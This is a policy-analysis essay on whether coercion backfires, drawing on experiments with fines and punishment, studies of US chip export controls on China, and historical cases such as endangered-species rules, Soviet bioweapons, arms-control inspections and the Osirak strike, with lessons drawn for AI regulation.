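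In those versions, the partner received the fine. When the experimenter received it instead, people who cared about others became more likely to do the task. Kornhauser and colleagues conclude that people treat a payment to the person they have harmed as the price of breaking a promise, and a payment to anyone else as a punishment.

Lawmakers can't assume that two penalties of the same size will have the same effect. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) found in experiments that people invested less in preventing accidents when they would have to pay a fine that went to good causes than when they would have to pay the same amount in damages. Perhaps an accident seems less bad if the money does some good.

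### Threats between two people

Fehr and Rockenbach, in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, studied threats in a game with 238 students in Bonn. An investor and a trustee each started with 10 units of money. The investor could send some or all of it to the trustee, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The investor also asked for a specific amount back, but the trustee could return any amount. If the investor sent all 10 and the trustee returned 20 of the resulting 30, both ended with 20.

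Some investors could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than the amount they had named. The table gives the results of the first experiment.

| | No fine available | Investor threatened a fine | Investor chose not to threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's final amount | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

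Investors who could threaten a fine but chose not to got the most money back. Those who had no option to fine got less, and those who threatened a fine got the least. But the investors chose whether to threaten, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who threatened also sent less money and asked for a larger share back. After adjusting for these two differences, Fehr and Rockenbach estimated that the threat reduced the amount returned by about 4.6 units.

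However, making fines available did not reduce cooperation overall. The 45 trustees whose investors had the option to fine returned 8.2 units on average, compared with 7.8 when there was no such option. The gains among investors who visibly held back from threatening a fine roughly offset the losses among those who threatened one. A government that has the power to punish may therefore gain goodwill by not using it.

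The threat reduced repayments most when the investor made a greedy demand, one that would leave the trustee with less than the investor. Trustees facing such demands sent back 22 per cent under threat and 60 per cent without one. For more modest demands the figures were 35 and 43 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fine was also too small to deter a selfish trustee, who could gain as much as 30 units by returning nothing and lose only 4.

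Most investors still threatened a fine when they knew that the threat was costly. Fehr and Rockenbach showed the first set of results to 50 new investors before they played, and 34 threatened a fine, about the same proportion as in the first set. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that these investors wanted to punish cheats even at their own expense. If officials feel the same way, they may keep a sanction despite evidence that it is backfiring.

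### Punishment within a group

Punishment increased cooperation in a game where players could contribute to a common fund. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token put into the fund returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. Each student ended the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed.

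The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce the others' earnings. Taking away 10 per cent of someone's earnings cost 1 token, and taking away all of them cost 30. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish others, so game theorists who assume selfishness would expect the option to make no difference.

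Punishment greatly increased contributions. In the sessions where the groups changed every round, contributions fell almost to zero without punishment. With punishment, they averaged 58 per cent, two to four times as much as without it. Students who contributed less than others could expect heavier punishment, so they had a reason to contribute more.

Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group richer, because punishment destroys money. When contributions are at 58 per cent, each member has about 27 tokens before any punishment, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. The group is therefore better off only if punishment costs less than about 7 tokens per person.

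Fehr and Rockenbach attribute the difference between the two games to the purpose of the punishment. A student who punishes a free-rider (someone who benefits from the fund without contributing) loses money and helps the whole group, whereas an investor who threatens a trustee is trying to get more for themselves. The penalties also differed in size, since a group could wipe out a free-rider's earnings for the round.

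People's willingness to punish at a loss can make a threat more believable, but it can also worsen a conflict. Fehr and Gaechter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, identify negative emotions towards people who don't cooperate as the immediate cause of such punishment. A government that felt wronged by a sanction might retaliate at a loss for the same reason.

### Fines on competing firms

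A badly designed fine can also change how companies break a rule. In *How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren, 2025), 279 people played firms in markets of three. The firms could vote to form a cartel, which let them discuss prices but exposed them to detection and a fine. Depending on the version, the fine was based on a firm's revenue, its profit, or how far its price exceeded the competitive level. The average expected fine was the same in each version.

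In theory, a cartel facing no fine would charge the monopoly price, 73.5 in this market. Cartels agreed on an average price of 75.1 when fines depended on revenue, 72.8 when they depended on profit, and 68.5 when they depended on the overcharge. A firm that raises its price slightly above the monopoly level loses hardly any profit, but its sales fall enough to reduce its revenue, and so a revenue-based fine. Regulators in Europe and the United States base cartel fines on sales, so they may be giving cartels a reason to charge more.

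Firms in the experiment had a cartel in 71 to 78 per cent of periods, with no significant difference between the three kinds of fine. After the authority broke up a cartel, the same firms formed a new one in the next period almost half the time. These results show that the threat of a fine doesn't always stop the offence. They don't show that fining cartels is worse than leaving them alone, because the experiment had no version without fines.

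An AI law that based fines on sales might have a similar side effect. A developer could reduce its possible fines by using a dangerous model only internally, where it would earn no revenue but could still help build the next model.

### From students and parents to companies and states

Companies and governments differ from the people in these experiments, which affects some of the lessons more than others. A company can work out that a fine is cheaper than compliance as easily as a parent can, and its lawyers will study how the fine is calculated. So the warnings about fines that are too small, that signal nothing worse will follow, or that depend on the wrong measure probably apply to AI developers too.

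The findings about guilt and goodwill are harder to transfer to AI companies. A parent who comes late has to face the teacher, but managers and shareholders may never meet the people a model harms. But some employees of AI companies care a great deal about safety, and a fine could weaken their position if colleagues began to treat violations as a business expense. None of these experiments tested this with real managers.

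The success of punishment in groups is a better guide to regulation within a country, or to an agreement that many countries enforce together, than to one state's sanctions against another. In Zurich, the students played anonymously and never learned who had punished them. They saw the other members' contributions in random order, so they couldn't follow one member from round to round and take revenge. A state knows who has cut off its chips and can respond for years. Chip controls meant to preserve the sender's lead also look more like the greedy investor's threat than like punishment on behalf of a group. But the trustee in that game could only return less money, and couldn't stockpile, look for another supplier or build an industry, which are the reactions that matter most for export controls.

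Simulation games, in which people play the leaders of AI companies or governments, allow a much wider range of reactions, which can include some that modellers have overlooked. But a facilitator usually decides what each move achieves, and players may do what they think the story requires. If half the teams responded to an embargo with a crash programme, that would be a reason to look for the same reaction in the real world, but researchers could not use that share to estimate how often governments react that way.

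## What export controls on China have done

China has responded to American chip controls by buying from other countries, renting chips abroad, supporting its own chip industry and restricting exports that American factories need. Economists have measured some of these reactions in company accounts and patent records, and found heavy losses and more research.

### From Huawei to rented chips

Until 2022 the main American tool was the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to sell to. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list. For most of the Chinese companies on it, BIS's stated policy is to presume that it will refuse a licence, although it can grant one. Before 2018 BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year, but since then it has added an average of 140 a year (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa,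 2026, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*).

In May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, to its Entity List for violating American sanctions on Iran. In 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, because of its links to the Chinese military. By default, BIS would refuse licences to export anything SMIC needed specifically to make the most advanced chips (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Securing Technological Leadership?*).

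In October 2022 BIS went beyond named companies and restricted sales to all of China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it extended the chip restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a May 2026 reminder from BIS that this requirement still applied. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended US export controls to more chipmaking equipment made outside the United States.

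The US then tightened its controls before loosening them. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced worldwide licensing for AI chips and a control on the weights of some advanced models. Four months later, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exporting some chips to China, replacing a presumption that licences would be refused with a review of each application on its merits.

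These rules left a gap, because a Chinese company could remotely rent American chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. BIS (2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between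 several linked data centres.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule formally repeals most of the 2025 framework.

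### China's countermeasures

China has retaliated mostly by restricting mineral exports. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its new equipment rule, China banned exports of both to the United States. In 2023 it also told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips.

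The sharpest exchange came in the autumn of 2025. At the end of September, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October, China announced that it would greatly expand its controls on rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets, and apply them to some products made outside China. Each government presented its own rule as defensive, as we would expect in a security dilemma. Under a truce they then agreed, China suspended its new controls, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

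Here China's threat seems to have worked as a deterrent, since it won a delay. But mineral controls can encourage substitution. China cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, during a territorial dispute with Japan. Alfaro and colleagues (2025), cited by Albertson and colleagues, found that the cut led to a surge of innovation outside China in industries that depend on rare earths.

### A rule from 2007 with a built-in comparison

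The clearest evidence that American controls can stimulate Chinese research comes from a June 2007 rule in which BIS restricted sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after a review and controlled the other 59.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported dropped products but no controlled ones. If both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, any difference that emerged between them after 2007 was the rule's effect.

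The affected firms imported 89.5 per cent less of the controlled products from the United States and 55.4 per cent less from all countries combined, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

The same firms spent 49.1 per cent more on research and development (R&D) than they would have without the rule, and applied for 41.3 per cent more patents. Patents related to the controlled technologies rose by 65.1 per cent and other patents by 41.6 per cent, so the firms were doing more than copying the parts they had lost. Liu and colleagues also found a rise in patents that the Chinese authorities later granted, which makes it less likely that firms were only filing worthless applications or copying foreign inventions.

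Chinese companies that supplied these firms with controlled types of product increased their related patents by 361 per cent, but from a very low base. The average rose by 0.07 patents per company each year, from about one patent for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The suppliers' other patents did not increase significantly.

These results have some weaknesses. BIS didn't choose the dropped products at random, since it looked first at how useful each product was to China's military. The Chinese government may have put more money into militarily useful technologies anyway, especially as it had launched a 15-year plan for domestic innovation in 2006. However, the two groups of firms had similar trends in R&D and patents before the rule.

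When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The supplier results are less certain because the records of who supplied whom begin in 2014. Some suppliers may have won their customers after 2007 because they were already innovative.

### Companies on the Entity List

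Entity List restrictions are much broader than the 2007 rule. They cover nearly everything BIS regulates and can make American companies unwilling to deal with a listed firm at all. Studies of the list have found much larger losses.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), compared firms that the US Bureau of Industry and Security listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 per cent. The fall was 14 per cent when patents were weighted by how often they were later cited.

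The entire decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners didn't patent less, and by some measures they patented more. This suggests that the list harms research mostly by cutting people off from each other's knowledge. A firm that loses only parts may be able to design replacements. Firms that already had many good patents suffered less, as did firms in sectors where China was close to the United States in technology.

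Albertson and colleagues studied company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that being listed by BIS reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. The losses grew with time. Revenue was 35 per cent lower after one year and 82 per cent lower after five, although the five-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

The researchers found no significant effect on profit or solvency (a firm's ability to meet its debts). They conclude that the list shrinks companies but, on average, doesn't put them out of business. But the study could hardly have found many failures, because it included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed firms had enough data.

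The losses may also be smaller than they look. Albertson and colleagues couldn't observe whether listed companies moved business to new companies that weren't on the list. A company that did so would record lower revenue even if the same people continued the same work under another name.

Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found better results for the targets. They found that listed firms increased their R&D spending by 195 to 248 million yuan a year, or about 28 to 36 per cent of their average. The firms also applied for more patents, including invention patents, which have the strictest requirements under Chinese law. Albertson and colleagues cite four other studies that found more innovation at listed firms.

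| Study | What changed | Comparison | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on 59 types of product; data for 2000–2013 | Importers of 18 types that BIS dropped from the rule | R&D spending +49%, patents +41%, sales −3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List additions, 2013–2019 | Similar firms in the same sector | Patents −10%, or −14% adjusted for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List additions; data for 2012–2024 | Similar firms not on the list | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36% |
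| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List additions to the end of 2023 | Other companies on Chinese stock exchanges | More R&D spending and patents, no clear change in profitability |

The World Bank study by Cao and colleagues is more convincing on patents than the study by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, which found the opposite. Cao and colleagues measured how each company's patenting changed after it was listed. The main patent analysis by Liu, Ruan and Zheng adjusts for industry and year but not for lasting differences between companies. The listed companies in their sample applied for an average of 32 patents a year, compared with 16 for the others, so some of the apparent effect may be a difference that existed before the listings.

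Their sample is also small and unusual. Only 46 companies were already trading on a mainland Chinese stock exchange when BIS listed them, and companies of that kind can raise money for research more easily than most. The draft, which its authors call very preliminary, gives conflicting results for the listed companies' direct suppliers, whose patent applications rose according to the abstract but fell according to the results section.

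The study of the 2007 rule is harder to dismiss, and its findings may be compatible with the World Bank's. The rule cut firms off from particular products, but their sales hardly fell, so they could still afford research. A company on the Entity List may also lose its American research partners and more than half its revenue.

### How suppliers gain while their customers lose

An export control can hurt the company it targets but help that company's Chinese suppliers. Suppose a Chinese telecoms company has sales of 1,000 million yuan a year and buys parts worth 300 million from the United States and 50 million from Chinese suppliers. After BIS lists it, the company can't make its best products and its sales fall by 40 per cent, so it needs only 210 million yuan of parts. If it buys 140 million of these in China and 70 million from other countries, its Chinese suppliers sell it nearly three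 times as much as before.

The larger market can make research profitable. Suppose the suppliers keep a tenth of their sales as profit, and a better part would cost them 10 million yuan a year to develop. Annual sales of 50 million yuan would earn them 5 million, too little to cover that cost, while sales of 140 million would earn them 14 million, which is enough.

Investors seem to expect the listings to help Chinese suppliers and hurt American ones. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that in the 11 trading days around the announcement of each listing, the shares of Chinese suppliers rose by about 3.5 per cent and those of American suppliers fell by 2.7 per cent. They also found more patents and R&D spending among unlisted Chinese companies that imported the same products as the listed ones, and among companies in the suppliers' industries.

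Crosignani and colleagues, in a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced trading relationships and found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. Suppliers elsewhere that the rules didn't bind also sold more to them. Chinese chipmakers, for example, could buy more equipment from the Dutch company ASML for several years, until American pressure led the Dutch government to restrict the company's exports.

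American companies left more business open to Chinese suppliers than the law required. They stopped selling to listed customers and also dropped some unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared that those customers would pass on restricted technology. In the next three years, they didn't find replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries. The average American supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. They also cut jobs, but not investment in buildings and equipment.

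None of this establishes that China as a whole gained. Cao and colleagues found that patenting by other Chinese firms fell slightly in the listed companies' technical fields, also fell in fields that build on those technologies, and rose modestly in fields that the listed companies had drawn on. Nobody has added up these gains and losses to estimate the effect on all Chinese innovation.

### Making chips and reaching the AI frontier

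Export controls can speed up China's efforts to make its own chips while slowing its efforts to catch up with the best American AI. Public debate often treats these two effects as one question.

Suppose that without controls China would have 100 units of AI computing power, 90 from imported chips and 10 from its own. With controls, it imports 20 units and triples its own production to 30. Chinese AI companies then have only half the computing power they would have had, even though Chinese chipmakers' share of the home market has risen from 10 to 60 per cent and a critic could fairly say that the controls had built up a rival industry.

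There is good evidence that controls have encouraged substitution. Cao and colleagues note that Huawei developed its own operating system after it lost Google's services. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, although both companies were on the Entity List. Liu and colleagues quote the response of Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, who said that Chinese technology was still "years behind" and that the controls were working. The controls could have encouraged substitution and still kept Chinese technology behind.

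Substitution is also easier for some products than for others. Developing an operating system takes programmers, while making the most advanced chips takes equipment that only a few companies in the world can make. The 2007 study covered a wide range of industrial goods and ended in 2013, so its results may overstate how quickly Chinese firms can replace today's AI chips.

The evidence on computing power is thinner, but it suggests the opposite. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The Business Times reported in November 2026 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*) that Moonshot, another leading Chinese AI company, had been relying on overseas data centres. According to unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its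 major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to them entirely.

If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would then advance at half its previous speed. A company that starts 6 months behind an American rival and advances half as fast would be 12 months behind after a year. The gap would grow more slowly if Moonshot made larger improvements in each release or found ways to train models with fewer chips. Under Gan's assumption about computing power and research speed, a company that lost half its computing power would slow by only about 30 per cent.

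Moonshot's estimate is a forecast by people with an interest in the outcome, who might play down the rule's effect to discourage the rule or exaggerate it to get help from Beijing. The estimate is also as much evidence about earlier policy as about the new rule. If Moonshot still depends on American chips, Chinese chips haven't yet replaced them, four years after the first nationwide restrictions. But if it could rent American chips until November 2026, the earlier rules limited its computing power much less than BIS intended.

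This makes the current gap between American and Chinese models a poor test of the controls. A small gap might mean that the controls don't matter, that Chinese companies evaded them, or that the gap would have closed completely if chips had been freely available.

### Is this a backfire?

One argument that the controls have backfired is that they may reduce America's future influence. A threat to withhold chips works only while the rival needs them. The 2007 study found that suppliers increased their research in exactly the technologies BIS had restricted, and Liu and colleagues argue that such a response could weaken America's influence over China. Alfaro and colleagues' rare-earth results suggest that this response isn't unique to China, since other countries reacted in much the same way when China withheld supplies.

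The controls may also have weakened the companies that keep the United States ahead. Crosignani and colleagues describe American suppliers' losses as collateral damage to the firms whose technology the policy is meant to protect. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that these suppliers' patents became less valuable and received fewer citations from other inventors. Chip companies pay for much of their research out of sales, so losing a large market could slow the development of the next generation of American chips.

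The opposing case starts from the purpose of the recent chip rules, which Morrison Foerster describes as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier AI requires. None of these studies found that Chinese companies have more computing power, or better AI models, than they would have had without the rules. The increases in patents and R&D spending show that firms were trying to adapt, but not that they succeeded. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the research after 2007 led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

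The evidence therefore fits a partial offset better than a backfire if the goal of the controls is to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Renting and substitution have cancelled part of the controls' effect, and the remote-access rule is an attempt to recover some of it. Backfire is a serious possibility, however, if the goal is to keep China dependent on American chips.

### China without controls

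Nobody knows how fast China's chip industry would have grown if the United States had kept selling to it. China wanted to make its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year.

The size of that fund illustrates the difficulty. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. At the growth rate between the first two rounds, the third would have reached about 300 billion. The controls might account for the other 44 billion, but that estimate depends on the 2019 round, which came five months after BIS listed Huawei. If the listing had already inflated that round, the trend without American pressure would have been lower and the effect of the controls larger. The government might also have raised more in 2024 for reasons unrelated to American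 pressure, such as the worldwide boom in AI.

Comparisons between companies can't fully solve this problem because they need firms that the controls did not affect, and since 2022 the rules have affected the whole Chinese industry. Even before that, listing some firms changed the behaviour of unlisted ones. Suppose listed firms increase their research by 10 per cent and frightened unlisted competitors increase theirs by 6 per cent. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of about 4 per cent and miss most of the reaction. If the competitors instead cut their research because the whole field has lost contact with American inventors, the same method would understate the harm.

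### Short and long horizons

The controls' effects may also change over time, because a ban affects companies as soon as they run out of stock, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, fell sharply and then began to recover in the fourth and fifth years. They suggest that new patents may explain the recovery, but this is a guess, and revenue was still falling.

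In the earlier example, controls cut China's computing power from 100 units to 50. Suppose it would have grown by 30 per cent a year without controls, but grows by 45 per cent with them because Chinese chipmakers have a protected market and generous state support. For a little over six years, China would have less computing power than it would have had without controls, and after that it would have more. If growth with controls were only 35 per cent, catching up would take more than 18 years.

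A government that expects the decisive period in AI to come within five years could therefore support the controls even if it agrees that they will eventually strengthen China's chip industry. A government that expects a competition lasting decades has more reason to worry about losing customers and influence. Most of the Entity List studies follow firms for five years or less after listing, and the remote-access rule had been in force for only 16 days by 5 December 2026.

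## What bans, sanctions and arms control have done in other fields

American chip controls are too recent for anyone to know their long-run effects. Governments have restricted other activities for decades, including logging, weapons programmes and the manufacture of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some of these restrictions failed or provoked harmful reactions, and others worked. The cases below illustrate different ways people and states react to coercion. They can't show how often coercion backfires, because they aren't a random sample of government rules.

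### Cutting trees before the rule applies

People who expect a restriction may hurry to do what it would forbid. In 1970 the US government listed the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines in the American South, as endangered. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it illegal to damage the bird's habitat, but landowners without woodpeckers could cut down any tree, including those that would soon attract the birds.

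*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) models a landowner's choice of whether to cut timber before endangered woodpeckers arrive. Suppose the timber would be worth $100,000 fully grown, and cutting it early would cost the owner $10,000. If woodpeckers arrive and officials find them, the owner can't cut the trees and earns only $20,000 from the land, perhaps by selling pine needles as mulch. The restriction would cost $80,000, so cutting early pays if the chance of a restriction is above 12.5 per cent. Better detection raises that chance, so in this model stricter enforcement leads owners to destroy more habitat.

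Lueck and Michael tested the idea on 1,199 randomly selected plots of private forest in North Carolina, using government surveys from 1984 to 1990. Owners had a 44.1 per cent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand of trees during that period if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171, the average in the area where the birds were most common. The effect was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within 5 miles, perhaps because the law already stopped some of those owners from cutting. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also found more cutting near woodpecker habitat.

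Lueck and Michael estimate that owners in the southern coastal plain cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres to avoid the law. That was at most 1.6 per cent of the area's mature private pine forest, but the cut land might have housed up to 76 colonies.

This doesn't establish that the law backfired, because it also protected trees where woodpeckers already lived. If the law saved 20,000 acres there, early cutting offset at most about three quarters of the benefit, but if it saved only 4,000, it backfired. Lueck and Michael could not estimate the acreage saved.

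The reaction seems to have faded after the government eased the rules. In 1992 officials roughly halved the area that owners had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 they introduced "safe harbour" agreements. Under these, according to News From The States, an owner must maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land but may remove the habitat of any that arrive later, after giving 60 days' notice. In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s.

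A more abrupt rush followed a 1999 proposal to tighten North Carolina's rules on draining wetlands. Landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. AI developers would have a similar reason to hurry if a government announced a limit on large training runs well before it took effect, or exempted existing models. But they can't bring a run forward unless they have enough chips. A government can also regulate models that have already been trained, whereas a 70-year-old pine takes decades to replace once it is cut.

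### Secret weapons under a treaty

People can also break a rule in secret. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It then ran a programme to make them, which Zilinskas (2016) describes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* as by far the world's largest.

The treaty didn't provoke this programme. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. The case is better evidence that a ban without enforcement can fail. The treaty was barely coercive, because the United States and the Soviet Union had removed the on-site inspections in Britain's draft, and a country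 that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Zilinskas attributes the expansion partly to the existing programme, the military's desire for new Western technology and the high chance of keeping the work secret. Biologists also wanted money to catch up with the West in genetic engineering. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the scientist who did most to win political support, reportedly said that the party wouldn't pay for new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

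The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Zilinskas thinks that decision may have helped Soviet officials who considered biological weapons useless, though it might look like unilateral restraint that a rival exploited. Supporters of the weapons probably replied to those officials that the Americans had secretly moved the work to companies and universities. American agencies had encouraged that belief by using a double agent to tell the Soviets that the programme continued. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that these messages didn't affect the Soviet decision.

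The Soviet programme had 40 to 50 facilities, but Western governments learned its extent only after the director of one facility defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times in 14 months to shut the programme down, without success. Western money later helped convert many of the civilian facilities and open them to outsiders, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

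AI has the same mixture of civilian and military uses that helped the Soviets hide their work behind a nominally civilian organisation. A leading AI project needs large data centres, which are easier to find than a laboratory. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what people do inside it, so an AI treaty would probably need inspections.

### Why states refuse inspections

Rivals rarely agree to arms control, even though it would save them a great deal of money. A state could prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating can't fully explain this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse because inspectors might also learn how to attack them.

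An agreement in their model has to meet two conditions. First, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Suppose a state receives concessions worth 10 for not developing a new weapon. A secret attempt would cost 1 and have a 20 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 30, so its expected gain is 5. The state will keep its promise only if cheating carries at least a 50 per cent chance of losing the concessions. A successful attempt would be discovered anyway, which provides 20 of those percentage points. Monitors can provide the other 30 by detecting at least 37.5 per cent of failed attempts.

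Second, the inspected state must remain safe. If inspections that thorough would reveal so many weaknesses that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. This is another form of the commitment problem, because the inspecting state can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

Coe and Vaynman use this argument to explain Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

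The two conditions also help explain which weapons states agree to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count. They didn't limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its defences were. In the Cold War, spy satellites let states limit missiles in fixed silos without sending inspectors.

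Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't safely accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

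Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that another obstacle to agreements is that today's leaders don't think failure would hurt them enough, and that the danger of nuclear war became vivid to their predecessors only with the Cuban missile crisis.

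By this reasoning, a limit on the number of large data centres would resemble the limit on battleships, since both are big and slow to build. A ban on one kind of training would resemble a limit on aircraft, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. An inspector inside a data centre might see model weights or military projects. A device that measured the amount of training without revealing the model would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor.

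### Bombing a reactor

Israel had tried to stop Iraq's nuclear programme by force long before those inspections. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it began operating.

In *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter disputes the view that the attack worked, but first presents the case for it. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the attack delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that it kept Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections stopped the programme permanently.

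Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* used new Iraqi sources and found that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later.

Whether the attack backfired depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel thought the reactor could make about 8 kilograms a year, France thought 4, and the CIA thought 1. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between several months and five years to make enough for a bomb, if nobody stopped it. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have done this in secret, because French technicians were always present and France could have cut off the fuel.

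Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered scientists to build a nuclear weapon. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no weapons programme existed before the attack, and it suggests that Iraq might have looked for another route to a bomb even without the attack. The attack probably made Iraq more determined and its work harder to monitor, but there is weaker evidence that it brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

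*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three such limited attacks, on sites in Norway, Iraq and Syria. It suggests that an attack is more likely to discourage a country that has barely begun a nuclear program than one that has mastered the technology and can rebuild quickly, but three cases are too few to test this.

Proposals to deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening data centres face a similar problem. A leading AI country would resemble the advanced case, because its researchers and copies of its model weights could survive a bombing. But it would still need new chips, and such dependence mattered for Iraq, which relied on France to rebuild its reactor. France never did, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

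### Threats that work before a programme begins

Economic threats may have prevented more nuclear programmes than bombing has. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting them. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. In 1976 the United States began making economic and military support conditional on countries giving up such weapons.

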